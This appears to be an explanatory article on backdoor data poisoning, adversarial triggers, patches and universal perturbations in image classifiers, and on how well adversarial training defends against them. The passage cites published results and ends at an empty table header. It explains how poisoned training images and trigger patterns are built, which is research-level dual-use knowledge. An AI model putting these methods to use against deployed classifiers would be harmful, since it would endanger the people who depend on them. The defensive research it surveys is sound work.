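# Robust training against backdoors and adversarial triggers in image classifiers: what it stops and what it does not

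## What are backdoors and adversarial triggers, and how is robust training meant to stop them?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed-limit sign". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A trigger is a pattern, such as a sticker, faint overlay or slight distortion, that makes the network misclassify many different images when added to them. Robust training is any change to the training procedure meant to keep predictions correct when someone deliberately alters the inputs or the training data.

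The network is a function with many adjustable values, its parameters θ. It takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and outputs a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The training set pairs each image with a label y. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the network's output is from the label, and training searches for parameters that make the total loss over the training set small. Training therefore favors any pattern that lowers the loss. If every training image with a small yellow square in it is labeled "speed limit", a network that relies on the square will do well in training.

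Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. Each image is 32×32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, making 3,072 numbers in total.

### Patterns found in a model and patterns planted in it

An adversarial trigger is a pattern that makes a model fail even though nobody has tampered with the model. An attacker finds one by searching for it on the finished model. The idea grew out of adversarial examples, which are single images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gives a wrong answer. Researchers then discovered universal perturbations, fixed alterations that each cause errors on many images and even on networks of different design. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes such inputs as bugs in models that nobody has sabotaged.

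A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants in a model, usually through the training data, and sets off with a chosen trigger. In the earliest demonstration, Gu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits but give a wrong digit of their choice whenever one pixel in the corner was bright. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one, the attack failed on at most 0.09% of marked images and raised the error on ordinary digits by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a second experiment, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a traffic sign. The network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, but its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an untampered network, so a user who tested it only on ordinary pictures would have no reason to suspect it.

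The two kinds of trigger overlap more than their definitions suggest. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, found that models often develop exploitable weaknesses on their own. A network may, for example, learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Finding a working trigger in a finished model therefore does not by itself prove that someone planted it.

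### How a trigger alters the image

The sticker on the stop sign is a patch trigger: it occupies a small region, and inside that region the pixels may change completely. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern and x' is the altered image. The mask m is 1 inside the patch, where the pattern replaces the original pixels, and 0 everywhere else, where the image stays the same. Multiplication is pixel by pixel. A 3×3 checkerboard in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, but each of those pixels can change from black to white.

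A whole-image trigger spreads a fainter change over the entire picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a second image, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into the first:

x' = (1 − α)x + αt

The blend ratio α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how visible the overlay is. Blending changes each pixel by α(t − x), where x is the image's pixel value and t is the pattern's. With α = 0.1, a pixel of value 200 under a black part of the pattern drops to 180. Chen and colleagues point out that the attacker can use a small α in the training images, so that people don't notice the pattern, and a larger α during the attack, to make success more likely.

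Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use a warp of the image as the trigger instead of an added pattern. They draw a small random shift for each point of a 4×4 grid, interpolate the shifts smoothly to all the pixels, and resample every image they alter with this same warp. Human judges trying to tell altered images from originals were wrong 28.0% of the time, against at most 7.7% for four older triggers. The networks at first learned to detect pixel-level traces of the resampling instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran corrected this by also training on images with other, random warps under their true labels. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network assigned 99.55% of the warped images to the attacker's class and classified 94.15% of the ordinary ones correctly.

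### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning part of the training set. In the simplest version, dirty-label poisoning, the attacker picks some training images of any class, adds the trigger and changes their labels to a target class. The network then learns to associate the trigger with the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 and needed only about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000.

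The weakness of this attack is that it relies on wrong labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the attacker needs access to the labelling process, and a human inspector can see that a picture of a truck is not a bird. Turner and colleagues found some of these mislabelled images using a classifier trained on only 1,024 trusted images. They used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images by loss, and the 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the 100.

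In clean-label poisoning, every altered image keeps its correct label, so the attacker can add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. When Turner and colleagues added the trigger to a quarter of those images without changing them otherwise, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A network that can recognise a bird by its shape gains little during training from also using a pattern in the corner. They therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One of their methods altered each image slightly to raise a separate model's loss as much as possible. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes, and the images still visibly matched their labels.

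*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned images and succeed less often. But they also evade checks for wrong labels, which is why the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats the labelling strategy as decisive for the choice of defence.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. Researchers compute it over either the target class or the whole training set, so rates for different attacks are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Turner and colleagues use the target class, and their 6% equals 0.6% of CIFAR-10 as a whole. *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label attack that requires only examples of the target class, reports rates of 0.5% of that class and 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10.

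### Who controls what

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The weakest attacker considered here can change only the image given to a trained model, and adversarial triggers are attacks of this kind. The attacker may know the model's parameters, or may search for a trigger on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target.

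A stronger attacker also controls part of the training data. Chen and colleagues assumed an insider who could add a few photographs to a face recognition system's training set but knew neither the model nor the other images. The insider added 57 photographs with a particular pair of sunglasses drawn on the face to a set of around 600,000. The system then identified more than 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as the person the attacker had chosen. Turner and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew more, including the network's design and the training method, but the defender still ran the training.

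The strongest attacker runs the training. Gu and colleagues considered a user who rents computing from an outside firm or downloads a ready-made network. A malicious supplier can poison the data, change the training settings or edit the model's parameters directly, and only has to deliver a network that passes the user's accuracy test. The backdoor can survive further training by the user. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, the new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% accurate on signs with the original trigger.

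These positions determine which defences are possible. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) divides defences against poisoning into filtering, robust training and model repair. Filtering removes suspicious images before training. It is easy to add to an existing pipeline, but it relies on the poisoned share being small, and an attacker who knows the test for anomalies can craft images that pass it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Model repair tries to remove the backdoor from a finished network, for instance by deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean images. It usually needs trustworthy clean data. Reese and colleagues still consider removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance an unsolved problem.

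Robust training keeps the suspect images and changes how the network learns from them. The defender does not have to identify the poisoned images, and many versions need no clean reference set. But the defender must control the training, so robust training cannot help a user who receives a finished model from an untrusted supplier. Nguyen and Tran set training-time defences aside because their attacker supplies a network that is already trained. Their trigger, an image warp, can also be used in poisoned data, as Gao and colleagues do, and in that case the defender can apply robust training.

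### How to measure success and failure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Nearly every defence lowers it, so it is used to measure how much ordinary performance a defence sacrifices. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker alters them. A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only alongside the attack used and the limit on the alterations. A weak attack misses many errors and makes the model look safer than it is. A certificate is a proof that no alteration within stated limits can change a prediction, so it does not depend on the choice of attack.

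For backdoors the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Turner and colleagues define it as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class, given that y ≠ target class ]

where f is the trained model and T adds the trigger. The condition at the end excludes images that belong to the target class anyway. Without it, an accurate ten-class model with no backdoor would score around 10% on a balanced test set simply by being right about the target images.

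A low attack success rate does not guarantee correct answers. If the attacker wants the network to classify a cat as a bird and the trigger makes it answer "frog" instead, the attack counts as a failure, but the prediction is still wrong. Gu and colleagues built backdoors designed to cause any kind of error, and one cut accuracy on traffic signs carrying the trigger to 1.3%. A defence against that attack has to keep accuracy high on triggered images.

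### Adversarial training and the case for it

The best-known form of robust training is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that have been altered, within a fixed limit, to raise its loss as far as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state its aim as a single optimisation problem:

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

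In the formula, an image x and its correct label y come from the distribution D of images that the model will be given. An alteration δ adds a number to each pixel value, which changes the image to x + δ, and the set S contains every alteration that the training allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the δ in S that makes the loss L largest. E averages this worst-case loss over images and labels, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing the parameters θ that keep the average small. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only δ = 0.

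In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the program searches for harmful alterations, usually by following the gradient of the loss in several small steps. It then updates the parameters on the altered images, keeping the original labels. The most common choice of S allows each pixel value to change by at most ε, the perturbation budget. With ε = 8/255, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may change, but none by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

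If the loss is small for every alteration in S, no attack that stays within S can succeed. Mądry and colleagues emphasise that the goal is resistance to a whole class of attacks, including ones that nobody has yet devised. A trigger is also an alteration of the image, so a network that gives the same answer for a cat under every permitted change should give it for a cat with a trigger, whether the attacker found the pattern after training or planted it beforehand. Gao and colleagues report that many researchers expected adversarial training to stop backdoors for this reason.

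Gu and colleagues doubted early on that a defence against adversarial examples would also stop backdoors. Neural networks are designed to recognise particular properties of an input and respond to them, and a planted sticker is another property that predicts a label. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) also supported this doubt with experiments in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, where networks became more vulnerable to backdoors as their resistance to adversarial examples rose.

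The intuitive case rests on two assumptions. The first is that the trigger lies inside S, the set of changes covered in training, but many triggers do not. Under a budget of 8/255, a pixel value can change by at most 8, while a black-and-white patch can change it by up to 255. A blended overlay with α = 0.1 can change it by about 25, and every possible overlay fits within the budget only if α is about 0.03 or less. A warp that moves parts of the picture only slightly can still change the pixels beside a sharp edge by a large amount. The defender can choose a different S, such as one that allows small shifts of position, but has to do so without knowing the trigger. Removing the limit would not solve the problem, because an unlimited change could turn a cat into a bird and make the label wrong.

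The other assumption is that the labels are correct. Adversarial training teaches the model to assign each image's label to every image within the budget around it. Suppose an attacker adds a faint overlay to a photograph of a cat and labels the result "bird". The original photograph lies within the budget around the poisoned one, so training now pushes the model to classify an ordinary cat as "bird" too. Correctly labelled cats push the model towards "cat", and nothing in the training objective identifies which labels are false.

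Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, turned both assumptions into the conditions of a theorem. They consider an attacker who may shift each training image by at most ε and may not touch its label. Write D for the original data, D̂ for the altered data and f for any classifier. Then

(average loss of f on D) ≤ (average worst-case loss of f on D̂, with budget ε)

Each original image lies within ε of its altered version, so the worst-case loss within ε of the altered version is at least as high as the loss on the original. Adversarial training lowers that worst-case loss and so limits the loss on the original. The inequality can fail if the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's, and it holds but gives only a loose bound if the defender's budget is much larger.

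Tao and colleagues proved this for attacks meant to reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary images, and the left-hand side measures error on those images. A backdoor attack is meant to make the model misclassify images that contain a trigger. The network in *BadNets* that mistook stop signs marked with a yellow square for speed-limit signs was almost as accurate on ordinary signs as a network without the backdoor, so a bound on its ordinary error would not have limited how often it misread marked signs.

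## How robust does adversarial training make a classifier trained on clean data?

When the training data is clean, the protection from adversarial training depends on how well training searches for harmful changes to the images, because a network trained against only weak attacks learns to resist only them.

### How the search works

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trace adversarial training to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who introduced it in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM alters an image in one step:

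x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry per pixel value, which is positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if lowering it would. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the whole budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. This would be the worst permitted change if the loss were linear in the pixel values, but in a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can miss the worst change. One-step training can also produce a network that resists FGSM but almost no other attack. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain this failure.

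Mądry and colleagues trained against many small steps instead, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). For each training image, the program does the following:

1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image and keep only the signs.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
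5. Repeat from the gradient computation until the chosen number of steps is complete.

One round of gradient, step and projection (written Π) is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. With these settings, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and each step moves it by 2 whether the gradient is 0.001 or 10. If the random start raises the value to 105 and the gradient is positive at the first two steps, the first step raises it to 107 and the second to 109. Because 109 is outside the budget, the projection sets it back to 108.

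When the search ends, the program updates the parameters:

θ ← θ − r · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

where r is the learning rate. The update makes this particular alteration less harmful. The next time the image comes up, the program searches again, because the network has changed.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst alteration. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The searches ended in very different places, but with similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

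### What TRADES changes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a widely used variant, TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split a network's robust error into two parts: natural error, on images that it misclassifies even without an attack, and boundary error, on images that it classifies correctly but that lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted change can push them across. The loss has a term for each:

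L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{δ∈S} D( p(x), p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for x, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two such lists differ. The label appears only in the left-hand term, which uses the unaltered image. The right-hand term penalizes the network for giving the altered image a different answer from the original, whatever that answer is. The PGD training described above instead trains the network to match the label on the altered image.

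The weight β lets the trainer trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, but raising it does not always improve robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, their network's clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while its robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% at β = 3 and then declined slightly.

### Why early defences looked stronger than they were

A defence can defeat a gradient-based attack without making the network robust. If a program rounds the pixel values before classifying the image, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow, but adversarial changes to the image still exist. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways defences obstruct gradients: operations that remove the gradient or make it wrong, randomness that changes it from one run to the next, and long chains of computation that make it vanish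 or explode.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues developed an attack technique for each type of obfuscated gradient they identified. They tested these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven.

These failures created a demand for a common test that does not depend on how hard a defence's inventors try to break it. Croce and Hein introduced such a test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and an attack that uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are fixed, so nobody can weaken the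 test by tuning it. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain defences, but they found no defence on which all four did.

Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used in the test. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method has 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

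*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed perturbation budgets. Its maintainers exclude defences that only obstruct gradients, and they invite attacks tailored to the listed networks.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that AutoAttack can miss harmful alterations, so its result is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. This is a particular problem for defences with a random element. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) describes a step that adds noise to images and then smooths them. The step raised robust accuracy by 6–9% under standard AutoAttack, but by only 2–6% under a more compute-intensive version that averages gradients over many random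 draws.

### The best results so far

Without adversarial training, robust accuracy is close to zero. Salvatore and colleagues measured an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and found 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The strongest adversarially trained networks do far better:

| Images and budget | Network | Parameters (approx.) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
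| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 365 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 365 million | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 300 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 200 million | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The plain WideResNet, a convolutional network, comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. ViT-L/2 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into small squares and relates them to one another. Wu and colleagues reported its figures themselves. The two MeanSparse rows come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The newest of these networks dates from 2024, and RobustBench lists only networks that someone has submitted, so better results may exist elsewhere, especially for ImageNet.

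*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a change to a trained network that replaces small variations around a feature's average value with the average itself, so that an attacker cannot exploit them. Such an operation also flattens the gradient, which made earlier defences look stronger than they were. The CIFAR-10 figures for networks without this change, 73.71% and 74.97%, are therefore safer to rely on.

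The CIFAR-10 networks needed far more images than the 50,000 in the original training set. Bartoldson and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million samples, about seven in eight from an image generator. Wu and colleagues varied only the share of synthetic images in training. Raising it from zero to 90% increased their smaller transformer's robust accuracy under 40-step PGD from 56.85% to 73.77%. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Bunzel found that 29 of the 30 listed networks used no extra images.

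A trigger can cause no more errors than an attacker who chooses the worst alteration for each image under the same limit on pixel changes. If AutoAttack found every harmful alteration, the best CIFAR-10 networks would correctly classify at least about three quarters of the images under any trigger that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255.

Protection falls quickly as the attack budget grows, even if the trainer raises the training budget to match. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a one-step training method gave 76.14% AutoAttack accuracy at 2/255, 42.43% at 8/255 and 32.13% at 12/255. Clean accuracy fell too, from 89.02% to 71.12%. A defender therefore cannot simply train with a budget large enough to include every overlay.

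### Whether scale can close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of combinations of network and dataset to predict how robustness grows. They varied the size of the network from 6 to 316 million parameters, the number of synthetic images from 5 to 100 million, and the quality of those images. For images as good as real ones, their formula for the remaining loss is

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

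where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants fitted to the results. Making N and D larger shrinks the first two terms but leaves E. With good synthetic images, the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Following this rule, they trained a network with 79 million parameters to 71.59% AutoAttack accuracy, about one point better than an earlier network with 267 million.

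The same formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network required. The prediction extends far beyond any network they trained, and it assumes the same kind of network and training. A later transformer from Wu and colleagues reached 74.97%, slightly above the 73.71% record, so a change of design can still help. But scale mattered there too, because that result took a larger network and five times as many passes through the data as their ordinary run, which reached 71.31%.

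To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network. The people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on the full altered test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

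Some of the altered images no longer showed the labelled class. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the image look like a different animal or vehicle. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

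Ambiguous labels explain a little over a quarter of the network's failures. In the other 1,902 images, people could usually still recognise the right class. The attack searched for alterations that would fool the network, not people, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, the 90.46% does not measure human robustness. Three judges from one research team are also too few for a precise estimate.

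Other work supports the narrower point that a change of 8/255 is not always harmless. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks at this budget that often altered what people saw as well as what the network predicted. In the trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognised more than 80% of images altered at 8/255 as tampered with. However, people can easily notice that a picture of a horse has been altered and still recognise the horse, so these trials provide little evidence about whether labels become ambiguous.

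Salvatore and colleagues give a reason to think that most of the gap lies in the networks. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a network assigned to a given class with more than 90% confidence, and measured how many independent directions these images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. If the region that a network treats as "cat" extends in almost every direction, nearly any picture is close enough that a small change can move it into that region. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had far more than the photographs. This correlation does not prove that shrinking these regions would make a network robust.

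### What robustness costs

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared networks on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.52 points on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. For ImageNet, Bunzel also took the ordinary networks' accuracy from an older training recipe, although a better one was available, so the true loss there may be higher.

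The average includes many old networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network, so on average they make about 13 times as many errors on ordinary images.

Training also takes much more computation, since every PGD step requires another pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary update, before counting the larger networks and datasets. Fewer steps are common on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, examined four networks trained with three steps. One-step methods need even less computation but are less reliable. In a comparison on CIFAR-100 in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025),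 one such method came within about a point of ten-step PGD at the smallest budget (22.68% against 23.78%). At the largest budget it fell to 0%, while PGD training kept 4.13%.

Another difficulty is robust overfitting, in which the network keeps becoming more robust on its training images, but after a certain point its robust accuracy on new images falls. One remedy is to test the network's robustness regularly on images held out from training and keep the best version. Another is to supply so many synthetic images that the network cannot memorise them. Wu and colleagues used synthetic data and softened labels, and kept the final version of their network.

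### Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Some loss of accuracy on clean data may be unavoidable because a robust network can't use every feature that helps predict the class. Some features are only weakly predictive, but an ordinary network can combine many of them to gain accuracy. If an attacker can reverse these features within the perturbation budget, a robust network has to ignore them and lose that gain. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that this conflict between robustness and accuracy exists in a simple artificial classification problem.

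*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves a related result for a model in which a feature points towards the correct class with strength η and an attack reduces this to η − ε. After the attack, the feature still points towards the correct class for easy images, where η is larger than ε, but points towards the wrong class for hard images, where η is smaller. In this model, adding hard images to the training set improves clean accuracy on other hard images but lowers robust accuracy on both easy and hard images.

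These proofs establish that the conflict can occur, but not that it accounts for the losses on real photographs. Part of the loss seems to come from a shortage of data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proposes reducing it with unlabelled images. An ordinary network labels them, and the robust network learns from those labels as well. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, adding synthetic images raised robust accuracy and also raised clean accuracy from 77.16% to 94.40%. Some of that gain is unrelated to robustness, because transformers do poorly on small datasets even without adversarial training. Still, the budget was the same throughout, and a conflict caused by the budget alone would not have shrunk with more data.

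Another reply is that the usual definition of robustness counts some correct answers as errors. If a permitted change turns a horse into a recognisable deer, a network that answers "deer" loses robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues found early evidence that attacks during training also create such images. If they do, the network learns to call a deer a horse. Forbidding changes that alter the class would remove this part of the conflict, but nobody can specify that rule as simply as a limit on each pixel.

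The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. In Bunzel's data, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. But none of the 184 robust networks that Bunzel could match to an ordinary counterpart beat that counterpart's clean accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points.

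## Does adversarial training protect against patches and universal perturbations?

Adversarial training with small pixel changes protects well against universal perturbations, which are also small pixel changes, but much less reliably against patches. Training on patches works better against patches, as long as the training patches resemble the attacker's. Neither kind of trigger needs poisoned training data.

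### How an attacker finds one pattern for many images

To find a universal perturbation, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε and keeps

Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ]

above a chosen rate for images x that the attacker has never seen. Their program builds the pattern up from a sample of images:

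1. Start with δ = 0 and take the first image.
2. If adding δ already changes the prediction, go on to the next image.
3. If it does not, find the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the boundary to another class, and add that change to δ.
4. Cut back any entry of δ that now exceeds ε.
5. Go through the sample again until δ changes enough predictions.

Patterns computed from 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 10/255 changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of predictions on 50,000 new images, depending on the network. A pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of one network's predictions. A pattern computed for the VGG-19 network also changed at least 53% of the predictions of five other networks, so an attacker may not need access to the target network.

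To make an adversarial patch, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, search for the patch p that maximises

E_{x,t,l} [ log Pr( target class | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

where A rotates and scales the patch by t and pastes it into image x at location l. Because the average E runs over random images, positions, sizes and angles, the search favours a patch that works in almost any scene. Brown and colleagues printed one and laid it on a table next to a banana. The network had classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence, and with the sticker in view it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well.

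Brown and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. However, the patch has to be fairly large to work on a network it was not designed for. When they tried it on such a network in a phone app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the image.

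### Training against universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that training a network on universal perturbations gave it only limited protection against new ones. They computed ten perturbations for the network, added them to about half of its training images and trained it for five more passes through the data. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of its predictions, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

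Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, keep updating the pattern while the network learns. Their objective is

min_θ max_{δ∈S} E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Training against universal perturbations looks for a single alteration, δ, that maximizes the average loss over all the images, whereas standard adversarial training finds the worst alteration for each image separately. After each update of the parameters, the program moves δ one step in the direction that raises the average loss on the current batch, trims it to the allowed size, and carries it over to the next batch. Since each batch needs only one step, training takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version computes both updates from the same pass through the network and adds almost no training time.

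To test the networks, Shafahi and colleagues searched for a new universal perturbation against each one, again by raising the average loss. They capped the loss of each image, because otherwise the search could raise the average by making one image's loss enormous instead of fooling many images. The results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
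|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| One-step adversarial (FGSM) | 91.42% | 51.0% |
| Seven-step adversarial (PGD) | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.50% | 91.8% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The perturbation lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about one percentage point, as expected, since that network was trained against the worst alteration of each image. It falls behind the universally trained network mostly because it is less accurate on ordinary images. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, likewise found that standard adversarial training was "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations but lowered accuracy on clean images more than necessary. Their method trains on a tighter upper bound on the error that a shared pattern can cause, and it lowers clean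 accuracy less.

The savings matter most on ImageNet, where universal perturbations usually have a budget of about 10/255. Shafahi and colleagues report that no network could resist per-image attacks of that size. Universal training raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, under a universal perturbation from 3.9% to 42.0%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%. For ResNet-101, a larger network, accuracy under a universal perturbation rose from 7.23% to 74.43%. These tests used gradient-based searches similar to the one in training, so a gradient-free attack might find more damaging patterns.

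### Training against patches

A patch exceeds the pixel budget used in standard adversarial training. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested the effect of this mismatch on networks trained to recognise ten people from photographs. They drew adversarial spectacle frames, covering 6.5% of the pixels, on the faces. Even the most resistant PGD-trained network fell below 40% accuracy under strong versions of this attack, and it recognised fewer than 70% of the unaltered faces.

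On this dataset, PGD training did make one network robust to the kind of attack used in training, which was different from the spectacles attack. That network, trained with a budget that rose in stages to 16/255, kept 73.62% accuracy when every pixel value could change by up to 8/255, an attack that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained on rectangles. For each training image, the program slides a grey rectangle across the picture and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then runs PGD on the pixels inside, allowing each value to change by up to half of the full scale, and trains the network on the result. On the face data the rectangle covered about 10% of the image. They tested the networks with a universal patch designed to make every face look like one chosen person. The table gives accuracy for patches covering different shares of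 the image:

| Training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
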